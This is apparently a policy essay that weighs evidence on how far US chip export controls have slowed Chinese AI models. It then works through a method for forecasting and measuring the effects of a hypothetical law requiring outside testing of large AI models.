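The most explicit prediction was about compute. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the aims of the 2022 rule included cutting China off from high-end chips and from the tools to make its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

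The same article predicts that China's shortage will worsen as demand grows. That suggests Chinese models would fall further behind, but few people estimated by how much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute, because China would start pooling its chips in a single national project in 2026, while American chips are spread over many companies.

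Sullivan's 2022 aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" belongs to the third kind and had no date. Anthropic does give a date, describing two scenarios for 2028. In the worse one, China catches up with or overtakes the United States with the help of American compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the stricter controls that this scenario supports.

### China's share of the world's compute

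Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. That figure is based on where the chips are, not who uses them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips and puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips draw. This method probably overstates China's share of computing power, because Chinese chips tend to do less work per watt.

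Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same top speed. It found reports and indictments covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, almost 90% of them in two cases that courts have not yet decided. Epoch AI made one estimate by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and another from the number of black-market sellers and their sales. Combining the two gave 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

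Epoch AI also says the reported cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. Given the interval for smuggling alone, China's share could be anywhere from 7% to 14%.

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as does Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. They also count Huawei's chips at their rated speed, which may overstate how useful the chips are in practice.

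China's chips are divided among Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and many others, so each developer has only part of the national total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as all of China owned.

The prediction that China would have much less compute was therefore right, but the controls are not the only reason. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese developers are also short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, an average of over $160 billion each. Alibaba might have budgeted more if it could have bought the best chips, so the controls may explain part of the spending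 gap too.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months by checking how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The measured lag between Chinese and American models depends heavily on how the models are dated. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 144.6 on the index, slightly below OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, which gives a lag of seven and a half months. But OpenAI had announced o3 and published results in December 2024. The lag from that date is more than 11 months, although the announced version may have differed from the released one. All such comparisons omit models that companies are still using only internally.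 The uncertainty in DeepSeek-V3.2's score, which has an interval of 141 to 147, would alone allow a lag of anywhere from about five months to almost a year.

Averaging the gap only on release days also understates how far behind China usually is. If a Chinese developer released a model every six months, and each was six months behind when it came out, the best Chinese model would be 12 months behind just before the next release and nine months behind on average.

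The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

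DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, but on a private programming test that developers could not have trained on, it scored 44%, compared with 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard. But it gave five fields equal weight, and two of the fields in which DeepSeek did badly, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

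Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has less of a stake in the controls and found a smaller gap. It looked only at hacking skills and at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the frontier.

| Period | What was compared | Months behind |
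|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Chinese models, Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models, hacking, UK AISI | 6–10 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, CAISI | About 8 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking, UK AISI | 4–7 |
| From January 2026 | Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index | 4 on average |

In the last row, Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, and not every open model is Chinese. None of these figures covers the years before October 2022, so they can't show whether the gap changed when the controls began. They do contradict the idea that it has kept growing since. The gap could still widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months and attributes it to both the controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

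Newspapers often report the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. During that year, Stanford University's annual AI report put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% by October.

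Such percentages mean little unless the reader knows the scale. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any predicted result, but it would reduce the gap to 20%. On ordinary tests, the percentage gap shrinks as both models approach full marks, even if one is still much better at harder work.

### DeepSeek as a test case

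DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

The reported number of chip-hours is plausible, because it implies that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal. But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek's report says, earlier research and experiments. If each H800 cost $30,000, buying the cluster would have cost about $61 million. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget therefore makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

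DeepSeek did use its chips more efficiently. It used only some of V3's parameters for each token and compressed the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also reserved part of each chip for communication and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slow links.

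Opponents of the controls saw DeepSeek as proof that China could do without the best chips. CSIS argues that Chinese companies can find workarounds that are nearly as good, citing R1, which roughly matched advanced American models. Epoch AI's index gives this view some support. R1 scores 139.3 and xAI's Grok 3 scores 138.7, though Grok 3 came out a month later and used roughly a hundred times as much training compute.

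Supporters replied that officials had since closed the loophole that let China buy the H800, so V3 showed what a good team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but offered little evidence about the stricter limits that followed. DeepSeek also published most of its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

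DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are strong evidence against the prediction that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese models far behind, but they can't show what the company would have built with ten times as many chips.

### The models of 2026

Three Chinese companies released leading models in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the spring. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the best American models. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

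American and British officials tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire says they found it about six months behind American models in hacking skills. He puts China six to eight months behind overall, slightly further than the AI Futures Project expected. The project's forecast depended on China pooling its chips, but the leading Chinese models still come from separate companies.

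McGuire, who wants tighter controls, argues that K3 shows China becoming more dependent on American technology. The White House says Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models to train K3. If that is true, K3 is better evidence of poor enforcement than of Chinese self-sufficiency.

Chinese developers have said little publicly about how a shortage of chips affects particular models, but their few statements suggest that the shortage matters. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers may exaggerate the problem to excuse weak results and support requests for state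 help, or understate it to reassure investors.

### What the gap would have been without the controls

A seven-month gap is consistent with different effects, depending on how far behind Chinese models would have been without export controls. The controls added nothing if the gap would have been seven months anyway, and four months if it would have been three. Chinese models might even have been ahead without the controls, in which case the controls set them back by more than seven months.

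A simple calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Suppose American developers use four times as much training compute each year, and everyone's methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a country with a tenth of America's compute reaches any given level of effective compute 12 × log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 11 months later. This gap stays the same while the country keeps a tenth, and widens only if its share keeps shrinking, so controls that work steadily should produce a steady gap. If the controls had cut China's compute from a quarter of America's to a tenth, they would have added a little over four months to the gap.

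The calculation leaves out distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts say efficiency also helps explain the progress. Distillation can keep the lag short even when compute is scarce, because a developer can copy some of each new American model's capabilities soon after its release. The controls could therefore have greatly reduced what Chinese companies can do by themselves, even if the gap is small.

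Several other kinds of evidence would help to show whether the shortage of chips was holding Chinese developers back.

In Epoch AI's data, Chinese companies trained most of their leading models of 2025 with 3.6 to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, not much more than DeepSeek had used for V3 the year before, although Alibaba may have used 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI's rough estimates for the American models GPT-5 and Grok 4 are much higher, at 6.6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26. This gap is probably the best evidence that Chinese developers were short of compute, but a shortage of money would produce the same pattern.

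Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much extra if they could get enough good chips legally, so a shortage of chips explains these prices better than a lack of money does.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Researchers could look for other delays by comparing planned and actual release dates, but developers rarely publish their plans.

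*Rationed access.* In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. American companies are short of computing capacity too. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting AI chips has risen by about 30% in 2026. Rationing in China is therefore evidence about the controls only where it is worse than in the United States.

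Europe offers a rough comparison, since European companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scores 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January. Unrestricted access to chips is evidently not enough to catch up with the United States, but it might still have helped China, which has more large technology companies and more AI engineers than France.

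Given this evidence, the controls probably had some effect. They seem more likely to have delayed Chinese models by a few months than by several years, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, legal chips such as the H800 and the H20, smuggled chips and rented ones.

### Why the verdict depends on timing

The case for the controls is strongest if very capable AI arrives within a few years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI and the vast compute it needs. It reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that experts expect training to take millions by 2030. China cannot yet make chips on that scale. On this view, it hardly matters if the controls lead China to build an excellent chip industry by 2040, because the important contest will be over by then.

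Compute would also matter after training if AI systems can do research or run cyber operations, because a country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. The gap in months between American and Chinese models would then understate America's advantage, which would remain even if China stole or copied the best model.

If such systems take decades to arrive, the controls look much worse. CSIS calls them "at best a short-term palliative" and warns that China's response could produce breakthroughs that leapfrog Western technology. American chip companies also lose sales that would have paid for research, and the United States loses leverage if the controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Suppose, for example, that China would have depended on American chips until 2040 without the controls, but becomes self-sufficient in 2034 because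 of them. The controls will have kept chips from China when it mattered if very capable AI arrives in 2029, but if it arrives in 2037, China will have its own chips, whereas without the controls the United States could still have cut off its supply.

That argument assumes the controls brought self-sufficiency forward by several years, which is doubtful. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND as expecting the state to keep supporting companies like DeepSeek even if the economy is weak. If the controls brought the date forward by only a year or two, the United States lost little leverage because of them, even in the long run.

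The case for the controls has a weakness on short timelines too, because a seven-month lead is valuable only if the United States can use it. Some researchers want American companies to slow down and spend the time on safety. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the value of the lead would then depend on how fast China caught up during the slowdown. They distinguish the progress Chinese developers can make with their own chips, people and data from the progress they get through smuggled chips and American models. If most of the progress comes from copying, a pause in American releases would slow China as well, and catching up could take much longer than seven months. If most of it is homegrown, China would catch up in about seven months.

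## How to forecast the effects of a new AI rule

Many forecasts about the GDPR, the AI Act and the chip controls were hard to score because nobody had said in advance what would count as right. Forecasters can avoid this by splitting a prediction into parts, giving each part a range and a data source, and then combining them. Experiments on forecasting also suggest averaging several people's estimates and expecting most policies to have less effect than seems likely at first. AI systems now come close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but there is much less evidence on how well they predict the effects of laws.

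### Writing claims that someone can check

Suppose a draft law would, from 1 July 2028, require an outside test of every AI model on the market trained with more than 10^27 operations. Each part of a forecast of the law's effects needs a quantity, a date and data that will exist by then.

| Part | Claim | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% chance that the duty applies on 1 July 2028 as drafted | Official gazette |
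| Coverage | 10, 30 or 80 models above the threshold on that date | Developers' notifications |
| Cost | $1 million, $3 million or $10 million per test | Testers' invoices |
| Response | Developers keep about three models just below the threshold | Compute reports from 5 × 10^26 operations upwards |
| Outcome | By July 2029, testers find a serious fault that the developer had missed in 10% to 30% of models | Test reports |

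Each part can have its own reference class. For the start date, the obvious one is the earlier tally of AI rules, in which three of eight took effect as written and on time, counting the AI Act as one rule. For coverage, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 in its conservative scenario, 30 in its median scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, so the same numbers are a reasonable guess for models above 10^27 operations in mid-2028.

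Forecasters have almost no past prices from which to estimate the cost of a test. In 2023 The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation would cost about €101,000 per model, so the $3 million here assumes a much deeper test. At the 2023 estimate, 30 tests would cost about €3 million in total.

Good evidence supports starting a forecast from past cases. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 86 teams of social scientists received historical data and made monthly forecasts for a year. On average, they did no better than a sample of the general public or simple methods such as assuming the historical average. Teams did better if they used simple models and relied on earlier data.

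### Combining the parts

Multiplying the central values gives the cost if the rule applies:

30 models × $3 million = $90 million

The cost ranges from 10 × $1 million = $10 million to 80 × $10 million = $800 million. Given a 40% chance that the rule will apply, its expected cost is 40% × $90 million = $36 million.

Each figure has a different use. A testing company deciding how many people it would need should use $90 million, because the law will bring it either about 30 tests or none. The $36 million figure suits an official comparing dozens of uncertain proposals, since the ones that fail will offset the ones that pass, though nobody expects this one to cost exactly that amount. The $800 million figure is for someone who has to know whether the industry could afford the worst plausible case.

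Strictly, the official should use averages instead of middle values, because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones. If the middle value of each input has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the averages are 37.5 models and $4.25 million per model. The expected cost is then about $159 million if the rule applies, or $64 million after allowing for the chance that it doesn't. If the rule applies, the same weights give the $800 million case about a 6% chance, and the cost has an 88% chance of falling between $30 million and $300 million. These figures assume that the number of models doesn't affect the price. If a shortage of testers pushed up the price whenever there were many models, very high totals would be more likely.

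Forecasters can use a different probability from the 40%. Five of the ten rules in the tally started as written and on time if the AI Act's parts are counted separately, and a 50% chance would raise the $36 million to $45 million. If no chamber has voted on the bill yet, 10% might be more realistic, which gives $9 million.

The calculation also assumes that a delayed or amended law costs nothing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the law applies on time, a 30% chance that it applies later in a weaker form at half the cost, and a 30% chance that it never applies. The expected cost is then 0.4 × $90 million + 0.3 × $45 million, or about $50 million.

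### Allowing for responses

Developers may train models just below the threshold to avoid the test. If the 30 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^27 and 10^29 operations, each tenfold band contains 15, and about 15 × log₁₀ 1.5 ≈ 2.6 models are within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold. If the developers of those models all reduced their training compute to just below the threshold, the rule would cover about 27 models instead of 30, and the central cost estimate would fall from $90 million to $81 million.

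A developer that invests hundreds of millions of dollars in a model has little reason to weaken it just to avoid a $3 million testing fee. But it might do so if the test could delay the launch by several months, or if a bad result could keep the model off the market. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long a test takes and how often models fail, even if the law's impact assessment includes only the fee.

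Developers' responses to a rule can reduce its benefit more than its cost. The three models just below the threshold would be nearly as capable as the smallest covered ones, and nobody outside the company would test them. A developer might also release a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, or withhold a covered model from the country. A forecaster who counts only testing fees would record a withheld model as a saving, even though customers lose a product.

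### Updating as the draft changes

Suppose a committee exempts models that anyone can download, which cuts the central count from 30 to 20. The governing parties then agree to support the bill, which raises the chance of an on-time start from 40% to 60%. The expected cost is still $36 million (0.6 × 20 × $3 million). Publishing only that total would hide both the one-third fall in the cost if the law applies and the higher chance that it starts on time.

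Other news changes only the probabilities. Imagine that a year before the start date, the technical standard for the tests is unfinished. Suppose that this is true of 20% of the rules that go on to start as planned and 70% of those that don't. The chance of an on-time start then falls from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 16%

and the expected cost falls to about $14 million. It helps to write down the 20% and the 70% before the news arrives, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one had expected it. The forecaster should also keep every dated version. Otherwise an evaluator may compare the final law's cost with a forecast for an early draft.

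### Who forecasts policy effects well

The closest research compares people's predictions of experimental results with the actual results. Two large American "nudge units" ran 126 randomised trials of small changes to letters, emails and web pages, meant to encourage actions such as re-enrolling in a savings plan. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the action by 1.4 percentage points. When researchers asked 237 academics, officials and others to predict this figure, the median answer was 4 points. People who worked in nudge units came closest, predicting just under 2 points, while researchers who had never run a field experiment predicted 5.

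But the people in nudge units did worse on nudges from academic journals. They predicted 3.3 points, while the actual average was 8.7. The median prediction across all groups was 6. Each group seems to have assumed that other trials would turn out like the ones it knew. A compliance officer at a large bank might make the same mistake when predicting how start-ups will respond to an AI law. Experience also failed to help in an earlier experiment that tested 18 ways of motivating people to press keys on a computer. Forecasters who knew the online platform well were no more accurate than others.

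DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied all 100 projects that researchers had posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, expertise in the field made no difference, and confident forecasters were less accurate. The platform recommends averaging forecasts, even if there are only a few, moving the average towards a realistic benchmark, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

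Forecasters can move a prediction towards a benchmark by taking a weighted average of the two. If a panel expects outside testing to reduce serious incidents by 20%, and comparable safety rules have reduced them by 5% on average, equal weights give a forecast of 12.5%. Equal weights are a guess, and a record of how far the panel's earlier forecasts missed would provide better ones.

Averaging forecasts helps because individuals are often wrong about which policy works better. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials. Only 65% of experts could tell which of two policies had the larger effect, against 50% from guessing. If 11 such experts made independent judgements, their majority would be right 85% of the time. Real experts read the same papers and share many of the same errors, so the gain is probably smaller.

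All these experiments had a control group, and most of the people in them had no reason to defeat the policy. Forecasts of AI rules also depend on how quickly AI improves, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict various risks. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But the experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI reached on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The institute says superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more.

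In a newer survey, respondents predicted the results of AI tests more accurately than AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI reviewed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering test, score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics test | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repair test | 88% | 80.9% |
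| Computer-use test | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

About half of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. Applied to the correct baseline, that would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. An impact assessment for an AI rule may be two years old when the rule applies, so its baseline could be much more out of date than this one.

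The wording of questions matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. It corrected its first report after a reader pointed out a mistake about a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. It is also unclear how well short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* leaves that question for 2030, when more of the 2022 predictions can be checked.

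### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, where 0 is perfect. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark.

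Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It adds that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

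A contest with live human opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of ten, so averaging works better without the weakest forecasters.

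Most of these questions are about whether something will happen, but a lawmaker needs to know what a law would cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) separates plain forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if a condition holds, and causal ones, which predict what the condition would cause. If lawmakers are most likely to pass the testing law after a year with many serious incidents, incidents may be more common in futures where it passes, even if it prevents some of them. A correct conditional forecast could therefore make a useful law look harmful. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. Researchers are now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

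*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) provides the best evidence on causal forecasts. Vivalt gave AI models the published plans of economics experiments and compared their predictions with results released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. (A standard deviation measures how much an outcome normally varies between people.) For five of the six models, about 80% of results fell within the range that the model had given an 80% chance. The models also tended to give wider ranges for results that proved harder to predict.

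The effects of AI rules are probably harder to forecast than those in Vivalt's sample. She chose studies with detailed plans, and 37 of the 39 she started with were randomised. The other two, on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are the closest to a new law. AI models may also overestimate effects, as people tend to. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tests the models on vaccination campaigns in Ghana and Sweden, cites earlier evidence that they can exaggerate the size of an effect even when they identify it correctly.

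An official could still ask several AI models for a range on each line of the testing law's forecast, at very little cost. Vivalt found that predictions tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer, so it seems sensible to give the models the full draft, the definitions and the data on past rules.

### Designing a rule so that its effects are measurable

Lawmakers can make a forecast much easier to check by collecting data before the rule applies. For the testing law, they could require developers, starting in 2027, to report how much compute they use, which outside tests they already buy and what those tests cost. These reports would give the forecast a measured baseline. They should cover models well below the threshold, so that officials could see any unusual cluster just under 10^27 operations and compare it with the pattern from before anyone had proposed the law.

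A staggered start provides a comparison group. The law could cover models above 10^28 operations in 2028 and those between 10^27 and 10^28 a year later. The two groups would also differ in other ways, so an evaluator would need to use difference-in-differences. It would be more informative to pick half the models in the lower band at random for testing in the first year and test the rest in the second. But developers might complain that chance had put them at a disadvantage, and a government that believed a model was dangerous could not reasonably wait a year to test it. Random assignment is therefore better suited to details such as the length of a test or the choice of tester.

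Officials should publish the assumptions behind a forecast, along with a spreadsheet that others can rerun. Harrington and Morgenstern describe a review by Hahn and colleagues of 48 American impact assessments from the late 1990s. Of these, 90% put a monetary value on costs, but only half valued benefits in money, and a quarter calculated the costs and benefits of alternatives. Harrington and Morgenstern also cite advice to publish the framework for an analysis early, because it is more credibly impartial if it appears before the interested parties have produced their own.

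A review should be scheduled before the decision it is meant to inform. For a law that starts in July 2028, a short report a year later could cover the number of models, the price of tests and any cluster of models below the threshold. Lawmakers could use it to adjust the threshold before many more models appeared. A study of whether the tests prevented harm would take longer, perhaps until 2031.

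### Objections

Collecting all this data costs money, and the results may not change anything. Harrington and Morgenstern cite research by Farrow that compared rules American agencies had issued with rules they had dropped. The dropped rules were not much less cost-effective, which suggests that impact assessments had done little to filter out poor rules. The effort put into an evaluation should therefore depend on the decision at stake. A $1 million evaluation with a 20% chance of leading lawmakers to drop a useless $90 million round of tests saves $18 million on average. For a rule that costs $2 million in total, or one that no government would change whatever the evidence, a few published assumptions are enough.

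People can also game the forecast. An official who knows that someone will score it may give a range too wide to miss, and a company may report high costs in the hope of a weaker rule. A common scoring method penalizes very wide ranges. For a range with an 80% chance of being right, the penalty is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If the forecast is in millions of dollars, a range of 10 to 800 gets a penalty of at least 790 points. A range of 30 to 300 gets 270 points if the result is 90, and 370 if it is 310. Testers' invoices are harder to inflate than survey answers about costs, though a company can still choose an expensive tester. It also helps if someone other than the ministry writes the questions.

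The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few cases. If outside tests cut a model's chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%, an evaluator would need about 200 models with the tests and 200 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The central forecast is only 30 models altogether. Asking more questions about the same events helps less than it seems to. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) sets 40 questions about what happened after policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and compares each result with an estimate of what would have happened without the change. But the 40 questions concern only five policies, so a forecaster who misjudges one policy may get eight answers wrong.

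Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by measuring something more common than incidents. A regulator could plant ten known faults in a copy of each of 15 models and count how many the testers find. This would give 150 observations, though those from the same model are not fully independent. A test that misses most of the planted faults is unlikely to prevent much harm, although finding them is not the same as preventing harm. Evaluators can score the claims about timing, coverage and price after a single law, because those claims need no comparison group. If governments recorded such claims in the same form for every AI rule, forecasters would have a far larger reference class after ten laws than they have now.
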